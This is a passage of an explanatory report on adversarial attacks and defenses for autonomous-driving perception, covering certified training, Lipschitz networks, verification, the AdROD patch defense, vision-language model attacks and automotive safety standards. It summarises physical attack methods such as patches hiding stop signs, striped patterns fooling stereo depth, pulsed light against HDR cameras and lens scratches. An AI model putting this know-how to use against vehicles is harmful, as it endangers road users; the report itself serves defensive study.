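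These mixed methods no longer guarantee during training that the full budget is safe. Developers get the certificates afterwards from a verification program, which uses tighter bounds and more computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, allowing the program up to 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images.

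| Images and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the wide network may be more robust than the standard network. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wide network would score 74.6 percent and the standard network 72.6 percent. The time that proofs take limits what can be shown here.

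At 8/255, the certified network loses so much clean accuracy that a carmaker would have to value proof very highly to accept it. The network misclassifies about 43 percent of ordinary images, while the average adversarially trained network on the leaderboard misclassifies 12.5 percent and still gets 53.4 percent right under attack.

There has been little progress at a budget of 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully, with 300 training runs for each method and test. At 8/255, the plain interval method from 2018 was still among the best for developers who care most about clean accuracy. At smaller budgets, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead.

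Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose settings, the results were worse in every case. Verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and the same networks came out best.

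### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz network provides a certificate by design. Its architecture limits the Lipschitz constant, the measure of sensitivity used in the law of robustness. Suppose the list of category scores has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. No attack can then change the answer if its l2 size is below

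radius = margin / (√2 × L).

Suppose L = 1 and the network scores "stop" at 2.1 and "speed limit" at 1.6. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5 / 1.414 = 0.35. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers "stop" by 0.25 and raises "speed limit" by 0.25. The size of this change is √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35, and with L = 1 the image has to change by at least as much. The certificate therefore covers a budget of 72/255 (0.28) but not 108/255 (0.42). Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because L would also grow tenfold.

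The formula is valid for any network, but it is rarely useful after ordinary training. The easiest upper limit on L to calculate is the product of the limits for the separate layers. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the product is about a million, and the radius in the example falls to about 0.0000003. The true value of L may be much smaller, but it is hard to calculate.

Designers of Lipschitz networks limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer to 1. Layers that shrink their signals would meet this limit, but they would also shrink the differences between scores and leave almost no margin. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, or close approximations, which rotate signals without stretching or shrinking them. An ordinary training step destroys this property, and restoring it after every step is slow.

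In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to train such networks with less computation. Each training step turns an orthogonal matrix slightly, using an approximation that adds at most five matrix multiplications. Small errors build up, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images. The network also avoids convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it does nothing more than shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its signals by one position and combines them using the orthogonal matrices.

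*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Lipschitz network produces its certificate in the same pass as its answer. A car could therefore calculate the certified radius for every frame, even one that someone may already have attacked. If the radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the clean frame would have received the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the network can misclassify a clean frame.

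The next table gives results for the largest *LipNeXt* networks. For CIFAR-10, the training set included images generated by a diffusion model. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget.

| Images | l2 budget | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
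| ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network's clean accuracy is close to the roughly 95 percent of ordinary networks. A budget of 108/255 covers any change of up to 1.95 levels in every pixel value, since 108 / √3,072 = 1.95, so the results can be roughly compared with certified training at 2/255. The Lipschitz network certifies about 10 percentage points fewer images but classifies 9 points more of the clean images correctly, helped by its much larger size and extra training images.

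ImageNet is still difficult. At a radius of 1, the Lipschitz network certifies 22.4 percent of images, compared with 37 percent for the original smoothing method and 54.3 percent for smoothing with a diffusion model. The Lipschitz certificate is exact and takes almost no extra computation, but a carmaker that has the computing time for smoothing can certify more ImageNet images at this radius with that added layer.

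Larger networks may narrow the gap. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, with no sign of leveling off. But the gain is small for the added size. Lai and colleagues' 86-million-parameter network certifies 37.6 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, or 40.7 percent with artificial training images. Hu and colleagues needed two billion parameters to reach 41.2 percent, though without artificial images.

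*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz networks to segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. Its training method lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

### Proofs about ordinarily trained networks

A carmaker might also want a proof about a network that was not trained to be provable. Verification programs try to produce one by using tighter bounds than intervals give. In the two-input example, a program that records h₁ and h₂ as formulas in x₁ and x₂ finds that their difference is 2x₂, so it gets the exact range, [0.8, 1.2].

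This works because the inputs to ReLU are always positive. If an input's range includes zero, ReLU may keep the value or turn it into zero. No single formula covers both cases, so the program encloses the possible values between straight lines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the rule for such approximations: they must include every value that can occur, and may include some that cannot.

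If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the problem into two cases, one in which a ReLU keeps its input value and one in which it outputs zero. It calculates new bounds for each case and splits again where necessary. With enough time, this settles the question for any ReLU network, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Fifty of them can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, and a large image classifier has millions of ReLUs. The exact problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is always fast.

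Verification of an ordinarily trained network of realistic size usually fails for one of two reasons. Often the network is not robust. At 8/255, attacks on undefended classifiers succeed almost every time. At much smaller budgets the network may be robust, but ordinary training does not limit cancellation or undecided ReLUs, and the verifier runs out of time. Adversarially trained networks are also hard to verify, according to Melis and colleagues.

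An annual competition tests the best programs for verifying neural networks. It had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 13 programs in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

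The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 claims about it. Some claims allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values, but Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. The result shows that programs can process a network this large, but it does not show that VGG-16 resists attacks of the usual size.

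The results for traffic signs were much worse, although the three networks had fewer than two million parameters each. The best network classified 96 percent of German signs correctly. In each of 45 cases, the programs had to determine whether an image would keep its label if every pixel value could change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. The winning program found a successful attack in 36 cases, and no program proved any image safe. These networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save computing power, and their signals jump abruptly between values, so other sign classifiers may be easier to verify.

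Two other tests came closer to what a car needs. In the first, the winner proved 66 of 72 claims about a simplified YOLO object detector, which adversarial training had made more robust. The detector's input images were only 52 pixels wide, and a claim held if at least one box still showed the right object. In the second, the winner proved in 93 of 100 cases that a classifier's answer stayed the same when the camera moved, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimeter.

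Verification programs can also make mistakes. The organizers penalized 8 of the 13 programs at least once for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. The winner received one penalty, and Vibecheck received none. Many programs reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, which can matter when two scores are almost equal. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

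When a network's robustness cannot be proved, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating how often the network fails. The method starts with random changes to an image, keeps those that bring the network closest to an error, and varies them again. If one in ten changes passes each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the program does not need to test millions of images to find it. The method works on large networks of any design, but it measures only the risk from random changes, not from a deliberate attack.

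### How the methods compare

The table compares the main defenses as developers usually apply them. A pass is one run of the base model or, for methods that change the training, one run of the finished network.

| Method | Kind of guarantee | Threat model | Retrain the model? | Cost when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None, only measured accuracy | Changes like those used in training, usually l-infinity | Yes | One pass |
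| Certified training | Exact proof | Usually l-infinity, up to 8/255 | Yes | One pass for the answer and two for interval bounds; tighter proofs can take many minutes |
| Lipschitz network | Exact proof | Usually l2 | Yes, with a special architecture | One pass, including the certificate |
| Purification | None for an individual image | Not tied to one kind of attack, but weak against patches | No | From about 0.2 to 17 seconds per image |
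| Smoothing wrapper | Proof with a small chance of error | Usually l2 | No, if a denoiser cleans the noisy copies | 100 passes or more, plus denoising |
| Patch masking | Exact proof for labeled test images | One patch up to an assumed size | No, though extra training helps | Usually 36 passes or more |

Whether a guarantee exists depends more on the method than on when developers apply it. Adversarial training changes the model but provides no guarantee, while smoothing and masking can provide proofs for a model that is already trained. Timing has a clearer effect on whether the burden falls on the developer or the car. Certified training and Lipschitz networks require a new model and reduce clean accuracy, but the model needs only one pass per frame. Smoothing and masking avoid retraining, but the car has to do many times more computing for every frame.

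## Whether the difference shows on the road

Most tests of both kinds of defense count mistakes on single images. A car records dozens of images a second and rarely acts on just one, so an attack that causes mistakes on many of them may not change how the car drives. Other attacks interfere with the camera, and robustness to small pixel changes does little against them.

### From a misread frame to the brakes

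The camera sends each frame to an object detector. A tracker links the detector's boxes to the ones from earlier frames and estimates how each object is moving. The planner uses the tracked objects to decide whether to brake, and a controller carries out the decision.

The tracker can make up for a brief failure of the detector. If the detector misses a stop sign that the tracker has followed for a second, the tracker can predict where the sign should be and keep tracking it for a few more frames. The software can also ignore a new object until the detector has found it several times, so that a single false detection doesn't make the car brake.

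Suppose a car brakes if its detector finds a stop sign in at least three of the 20 frames recorded in one second. If an attack hides the sign in half of all frames, with each frame affected independently, the car still brakes more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the attack hides it in 90 percent of frames, the car brakes about 32 percent of the time.

On the road, a detector tends to miss an object in many consecutive frames, because an attack works better at some distances than at others. In a field test of the defense described in *AdROD*, a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch on it. Between 20 and 12 meters away, the patch was too small in the image to work, and an unprotected detector found the sign. The patch then hid the sign from that detector in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 meters and in every frame between 8 and 4 meters. A car traveling at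 40 km/h (25 mph) needs about 12 meters to stop when braking at 5 m/s². It would stop in time if it acted on the early detections, but not if it stopped tracking the sign when the detector lost it.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how attacks on object detectors affect driving. The researchers placed four popular detectors in a model of the whole driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and tested three published attacks that hide objects. They measured outcomes such as collision rates instead of counting misread frames. They also identified weaknesses in the attacks that limited their effect on driving, and developed a stronger attack, SysAdv.

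SysAdv differs from earlier attacks in how it chooses the size of the sign in the images used to design the patch. According to *AdROD*, Eykholt and colleagues' method treats all sizes as equally likely, while SysAdv takes the sizes from recorded drives. A car that approaches a sign from 40 meters away at constant speed spends half its time more than 20 meters away, when the sign still looks small. A patch that works mainly in close-ups may therefore start working too late.

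### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The researchers called this black-box attack the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

The larger set of tests in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, showed that such results do not apply to commercial cars in general, probably because many systems store the signs they have detected.

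Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90 percent of frames, again independently, and the sign is in view for 30 frames. On average, the detector misses the sign in 27 of them. But if the car remembers signs, a single detection is enough, and the chance that the attack succeeds in all 30 frames is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If that attack works in 10 percent of frames, the chance of at least one false detection over 30 frames is about 96 percent, and the car may then store the false sign.

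The researchers developed new measures of attack success that account for this memory. The memory works outside the vision model, so it protects the car much as a defense added after training would, even if its designers meant it only to handle ordinary detection errors.

### How AdROD works

*AdROD* describes one of the few defenses tested beyond digital images, with a printed patch and a moving vehicle. For each frame, small generator networks turn random numbers into several different sets of changes to the detector's weights, so the attacker's target keeps changing. The changes take the same compact form as Elytra's patches, which reduces the size of the generators from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

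Each altered detector also receives its own scrambled copy of the image. The system divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels inside each block, in an order that depends on the same random numbers. During training, each detector learns to read its own scrambled copies, and a penalty discourages the detectors from having similar weights. This makes a patch that fools one detector less likely to fool the others.

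AdROD counts as an added layer because the original detector keeps its weights and still processes the unscrambled image. The altered detectors have different weights, but they work alongside the original. The team trained the generators only on ordinary images, without attacks.

Varying only the weights or only the scrambling does not protect the detector enough. The team tested SysAdv patches on digital pictures of stop signs and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the sign, mislabeled it or put the box in the wrong place. The attack succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when only the weights varied, 49.8 percent when only the scrambling varied, and 19.5 percent when both varied.

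One of the two versions, AdROD-I, runs ten altered detectors on every frame. They tend to disagree more about a real object under attack than about a false detection, so the system keeps an uncertain box if it is among the ten boxes they disagree about most. This takes about 13 times as long as running the original detector. On a Jetson AGX Xavier board, AdROD-I processes 5.4 frames a second.

AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If an object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames, the system runs the altered detectors one at a time until one finds it. Without an attack, AdROD-II adds about 3 percent to the processing time. Under attack, it averages 13.9 frames a second on the same board.

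### AdROD on the road and in a simulator

The team first tested AdROD on a private road with a printed SysAdv patch. Later, a third party ran a vehicle security challenge with a vehicle traveling at 20 km/h and its camera recording 10 frames a second. The challenge used two versions of the patch, each designed for a different image resolution. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Printed patch on a stop sign | No defense | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
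|---|---|---|---|
| Private road | Up to 100%, depending on distance | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Vehicle challenge, high-resolution patch | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Vehicle challenge, low-resolution patch | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

The defense was less effective in the challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign appear smaller. The test also seems to have been short. The three figures for the high-resolution patch equal 22, 9 and 10 out of 29, which suggests a recording of 29 frames, or about three seconds. If so, the results for the two versions of AdROD differ by only one frame.

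The unprotected detector still found the sign in seven frames, so a car that needs only three detections might have stopped without any defense, depending on when those frames came. The team received the recordings after the drive, so AdROD did not control the vehicle.

Simulator tests showed how detection affected braking. The simulated car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. With AdROD-I, it missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h. With AdROD-II, which reacts only after losing an object, it missed none up to 35 km/h and occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. Without a defense, missed stops increased rapidly with speed. At 40 km/h, the car missed more than half its stops in one test in which the patch's brightness partly matched the surroundings.

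In these tests, the car's detections normally updated 20 times a second, much faster than AdROD-I can run on the Jetson board. When the team reduced the rate to between 5 and 10 updates a second at 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops, but AdROD-II missed more. The tests are good evidence that the defense can change how a car drives, but they cover only one kind of attack and one maneuver in a simulator.

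The team also compared AdROD with a detector they had adversarially trained on stop signs with patches. The next table shows attack success on digital images.

| Object and patch | No defense | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
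| Car, freely placed patch | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD-I on stop signs and added no processing time, but it protected other objects much less or not at all. A carmaker would presumably train its detector on attacks against every important kind of object, so the comparison exaggerates the weakness of built-in robustness. ObjectSeeker, the masking layer that can certify some detections, took about 97 times as long as the plain detector, and SysAdv still succeeded on 65.1 percent of stop signs. This is consistent with ObjectSeeker's weak certified protection against patches placed directly on an object.

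AdROD protects only against attacks that hide, mislabel or misplace real objects, not against attacks that create false ones. AdROD-II also doesn't activate its defense if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view, because the tracker can't lose an object it never followed.

### Whether AdROD's attackers adapted

The printed patches in the road tests targeted an ordinary detector, so the results show how AdROD performs against an attacker who is unaware of it. The road tests did not include adaptive attacks.

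The team did test adaptive attacks on digital images, in which the attacker knew how AdROD worked but not the random numbers it would draw for each frame. The most successful attack optimized the patch against the original detector and two altered ones, raising the success rate from 19.5 to 25.7 percent. Another attack, designed to make the detectors agree so that AdROD-I would discard the hidden object, did worse.

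When an attacker with the same knowledge optimized the patch against ten altered detectors, the success rate fell to 15.3 percent. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary patch, which succeeds 19.5 percent of the time, so the lower figure means the search for a better patch failed. Even against the unprotected detector, the new patch succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for the ordinary patch. A longer or better search might therefore succeed more than 25.7 percent of the time. AdROD's resistance to informed attackers is promising but needs an outside re-test of the kind that reduced DiffPure's figures.

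### Comparing defenses on driving software

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of defense on OpenPilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's vision model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle and measured the error in the estimate. Errors are positive when the model overestimated the distance and negative when it underestimated it. The results below are for Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

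| Defense | Average error within 20 meters | Average error at 60 to 80 meters | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion purifier | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |

Without a defense, a vehicle 15 meters ahead might seem to be almost 50 meters away, and the car could fail to brake. The random changes largely corrected this but made distant vehicles seem much too close, which could cause needless braking. Adversarial training gave the best balance and added no delay. But with random noise in the image, the adversarially trained model's average error at 60 to 80 meters was −43 meters. This may be an outlier, since its errors at that distance were under 1.5 meters for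 the other attacks.

The comparison has the same weakness as the Elytra tests because Chen and colleagues reused attacks made in advance and did not tune them to each defense. The table therefore shows only how the defenses perform against an attacker who ignores them. Their adversarial training also used premade attacks, which probably made it less effective than training with new ones generated during training. They did not test whether a car would brake or crash.

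Their tests on stop signs are less informative. Auto-PGD should be much stronger than a single-step attack, but the YOLOv8 detector scored 95.1 percent on a standard measure of detection quality under Auto-PGD, 72.7 percent under the single-step attack and 70.5 percent under random noise. These results match warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and indicate that Auto-PGD was not working properly here, so high scores under that attack are weak evidence that the defenses work.

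### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) found that such models resisted some attacks on driving tasks without adversarial training. They took six existing models and trained them further on ordinary examples of naming traffic signs, finding cars, and choosing whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. They then tested the models on shadows cast across signs, patches that look like dirt on the road, and camouflage painted on cars, none of which had appeared in training.

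The shadows lowered the vision-language models' accuracy on signs by 8.6 to 15.8 percentage points. NVILA-8B, one of the best, fell from 99.0 to 86.0 percent. Two conventional classifiers fell much further, from 94.9 to 55.8 percent and from 96.2 to 23.1 percent. Adversarial training raised the conventional models' accuracy on shadowed signs to 69 and 60 percent but reduced their accuracy on clean signs to 74 and 68 percent.

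This result may not show a third way to get robustness, without adversarial training or an added layer. Researchers originally developed all three attacks to fool conventional models, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not design new ones for the vision-language models. The vision-language models are also far larger and have learned from far more images, which Zimmerli and colleagues found helps against attacks that use no knowledge of the model.

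Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) did design attacks for such models in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested three others built for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a simulator, they placed a patch on a bus shelter near a crosswalk to try to make the model recommend driving on as a pedestrian crossed. The attack needed no gradients, and it improved the patch using a model's answers to about 6,000 queries.

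Each patch succeeded between 71.7 and 84.4 percent of the time on the model it was made for, and between 58.3 and 72.1 percent on the other two. Attacks still succeeded 58 to 64 percent of the time when the models' answers were combined. Patches made for a different model also changed the answer in 64.7 to 79.4 percent of frames during the approach. A tracker can compensate for a few bad frames, but not reliably for an error that affects most frames.

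The two studies used different models and tasks, so the second does not directly refute the first. But it shows that a vision-language design does not by itself make a model robust. The first study's result is best read as resistance to attacks made for other models.

Speed is another obstacle. MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured 851 milliseconds per answer for one model and 80 for NVILA, both on a data-center processor that few cars could accommodate. Compressing the slower model to save memory made it even slower. They suggest running a vision-language model alongside a car's existing vision system, which would make it an added layer.

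### Attacks that begin in the camera

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses in meters and d the shift in pixels, then

distance = f × B / d.

Suppose f = 700 and B = 0.12. An object 10 meters away then shifts by 8.4 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 4.4 and 12.4 pixels match almost as well. The first would put the object 19.1 meters away and the second 6.8 meters.

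*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can exploit this ambiguity. The paper traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and finds that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the estimated distance. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, the attack could make an obstacle seem up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving system. In simulations, the attack could work at speeds up to 40 km/h.

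The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) also reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error by accident.

A second attack targets high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which combine several exposures of the same scene. A short exposure keeps detail in bright areas, and a long one brings out dark areas. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsing light at such cameras. A pulse may strike during one exposure and miss the others, so the camera combines pictures taken under very different lighting.

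Suppose a camera takes three exposures and averages them to estimate the scene's brightness. If a pulse adds 30 times the normal light to one exposure, the estimate rises from 1 to 1 + 30/3 = 11. The camera may then darken the whole picture to compensate, or discard that exposure and keep only the darker ones.

The effect varied between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80 percent darker than under a steady light, but several other cameras produced brighter images. Some frames from a camera that was not using HDR were also much darker, so the way HDR combines exposures does not explain every failure. The effect weakened with distance and in brighter surroundings.

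Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot in a parked car, with the light 3 meters in front of the camera. In 23 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50 percent darker. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but during the attack it showed neither. The researchers could not tell which part of the software had failed, and the test did not show whether a moving car would crash.

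### Why pixel robustness is not enough

Adversarial training usually assumes a correct image with a small change to each pixel value, and neither attack fits that assumption. Striped patterns can fool a stereo camera even when both images are accurate, because the error comes from matching them. Two of the matching programs that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested use fixed rules, so they have no trained weights to make robust. Pulsed light can halve a pixel value of 120, a change of 60 levels, while the usual limit in adversarial training is 8. It can also remove detail that no model could recover from the finished image.

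A developer could include such images in training, but an attacker can adapt. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, put small scratches on a camera's protective cover. Headlights or reflected sunlight hitting the scratches produced a streak that changed the estimated distance to another vehicle. In the strongest physical test, the estimate was about 26 meters when it should have been about 20. Adversarial training did not stop the attack, because the researchers could design new scratches against the retrained model. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked removing real parts of the scene.

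Added layers may work better if they check the camera's measurements before the vision model uses them. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that looks for an exposure with abnormal brightness and leaves it out of the combined image. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the altered exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60.5 to 12.6 percent. The test was easy, however, because the attack altered only the long exposure in every scene. The filter took 109 milliseconds per image, although the developers had not optimized it for speed.

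Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed a method for stereo cameras that detects suspicious matches and suppresses the distance errors they cause. According to the University of Florida, the team also modified AI-based depth models to respond differently to repeating patterns. These remedies address the cause of the error, so they may also help with striped fences and other harmless patterns.

### What a second sensor can do

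A second camera does not necessarily help. When He and colleagues scratched only one side of a commercial stereo camera, it measured the distance to a surface as about 2 meters when the actual distance was 21 meters. The camera has to match the two images to calculate a distance, so damage to either one can spoil the result.

Lidar and radar are more independent, because they measure distance without matching two pictures. If the stereo camera puts a vehicle 8 meters ahead and lidar puts it 20 meters ahead, the car can detect the conflict and may avoid braking unnecessarily. Like any independent check, this requires the car to compare the distances before merging them. The car must also decide which sensor to trust. If it always chooses the shorter distance to be safe, an attacker can still make it brake.

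Pulsed light aimed at a camera does not directly affect radar or lidar, so those sensors could still detect a pedestrian. Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may not replace the camera for lane markings, traffic lights or the words on signs. A car may also keep relying on a damaged image if the camera reports no fault. Neither Domeke and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested their attacks on a vehicle that combines cameras with radar or lidar.

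## What safety standards and laws require of carmakers

Before release, a carmaker must argue that a car is safe enough to sell, which includes justifying its defenses against attacks. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an official authority must also approve each new type of vehicle. The carmaker must keep the safety argument valid for as long as the cars are in use, even as researchers keep publishing new attacks. Protection added after training and robustness built in during training provide different evidence for that argument, and different events can undermine each.

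### Three kinds of evidence for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a carmaker might claim that no sticker covering up to 2 percent of the image can hide a stop sign from the vision model.

The claim makes sense only if "the image" means a picture cropped closely around the sign. A full high-definition frame has about 2.07 million pixels, so 2 percent is about 41,500. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a standard American stop sign, 0.76 meters wide, appears 38 pixels wide from 20 meters away and covers about 1,200 pixels. It doesn't fill 2 percent of the frame until the car is less than 3.5 meters away. At greater distances, a sticker within the 2 percent limit could cover the whole sign, and no vision model could read it.

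The carmaker could support the narrower claim with a test. If engineers try 300 randomly chosen stickers and none hides the sign, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such stickers work. An attacker doesn't pick at random, so a better test has experts search for a sticker that works. Even if the experts find none, someone else might find a stronger attack.

A certificate proves that no patch of a given size can make the model misread a particular picture. Double masking, for example, certified about 62 percent of ImageNet pictures. A carmaker with a similar result for stop signs could claim only that, for about 62 percent of its test pictures, no such sticker would fool the model. The proof assumes that the attacker uses one patch of the expected size and shape, and it doesn't show whether the test pictures resemble what the car will meet on the road.

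With a monitor and a fallback, the carmaker can accept that a sticker may hide a stop sign from the camera model and argue that the car will stop anyway. For example, the monitor might compare the model's output with a stored map and slow the car if an expected stop sign is missing. The carmaker is then making a claim about the car rather than the model, which is closer to what an authority wants to know. The argument holds only if the map is up to date, the monitor reacts in time and slowing down is safe.

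The next table shows how each argument could fail after the car goes on sale.

| Evidence | Event that reopens the argument | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Someone publishes a stronger attack | Repeat the tests, and retrain the model or add a layer if it fails |
| Certificate | Attackers use larger stickers, or several at once | Certify against a larger threat, which lowers certified accuracy |
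| Monitor with fallback | A town puts up a stop sign that is not on the map | Update the map or add another source of information |

Different kinds of evidence are most useful when their assumptions are unlikely to fail together. A larger sticker could defeat a robust model and also be too large for a masking certificate to cover, but it would not affect a map.

### Random failures and deliberate attacks

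Traditional safety engineering relies heavily on failure rates. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a software fault. Its suggested target for functions whose failure would be most dangerous is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of one million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would have at most about three such failures a year, scattered among different cars and places.

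A sticker on a road sign causes failures that are concentrated at one junction. If 200 cars of one model pass the sign each day and the sticker works on 80 percent of them, 160 cars a day miss it. The failure rate per hour of driving depends on how many people put up stickers, which cannot be measured in a laboratory. The rate could rise sharply after someone posts a printable pattern, even though the cars have not changed.

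Cybersecurity engineers usually estimate how hard an attack is rather than how often it will happen. One method in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment that an attacker needs. Robustness built in during training and protection added afterward can both raise these scores, while published attack software lowers them.

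ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system does not perform well enough, such as when a camera model misreads a sign in low sun. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers graffiti that happens to hide a stop sign, but a pattern designed to hide the sign is a cybersecurity matter, even though the car makes the same mistake. A carmaker has good reason to share test results between its safety and cybersecurity teams, because a striped pattern that fools a stereo camera, for example, may be a fence or an attack.

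The newest of these documents, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI. It covers dangerous behavior caused by hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies", which include wrong answers from a model that is working as designed. It describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

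Clause 10 of the final draft covers architectural and development measures, according to ISO's published contents list. An added layer is an architectural measure because it changes how the system's parts fit together, while adversarial training is a development measure. Other clauses cover the use of ISO 26262 for AI, the categories of evidence in a safety argument, and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. The document is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

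### Approval for cybersecurity

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is binding for type approval in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. Under the regulation, an authority first certifies the carmaker's system for managing cybersecurity, for up to three years at a time, and then assesses each type of vehicle.

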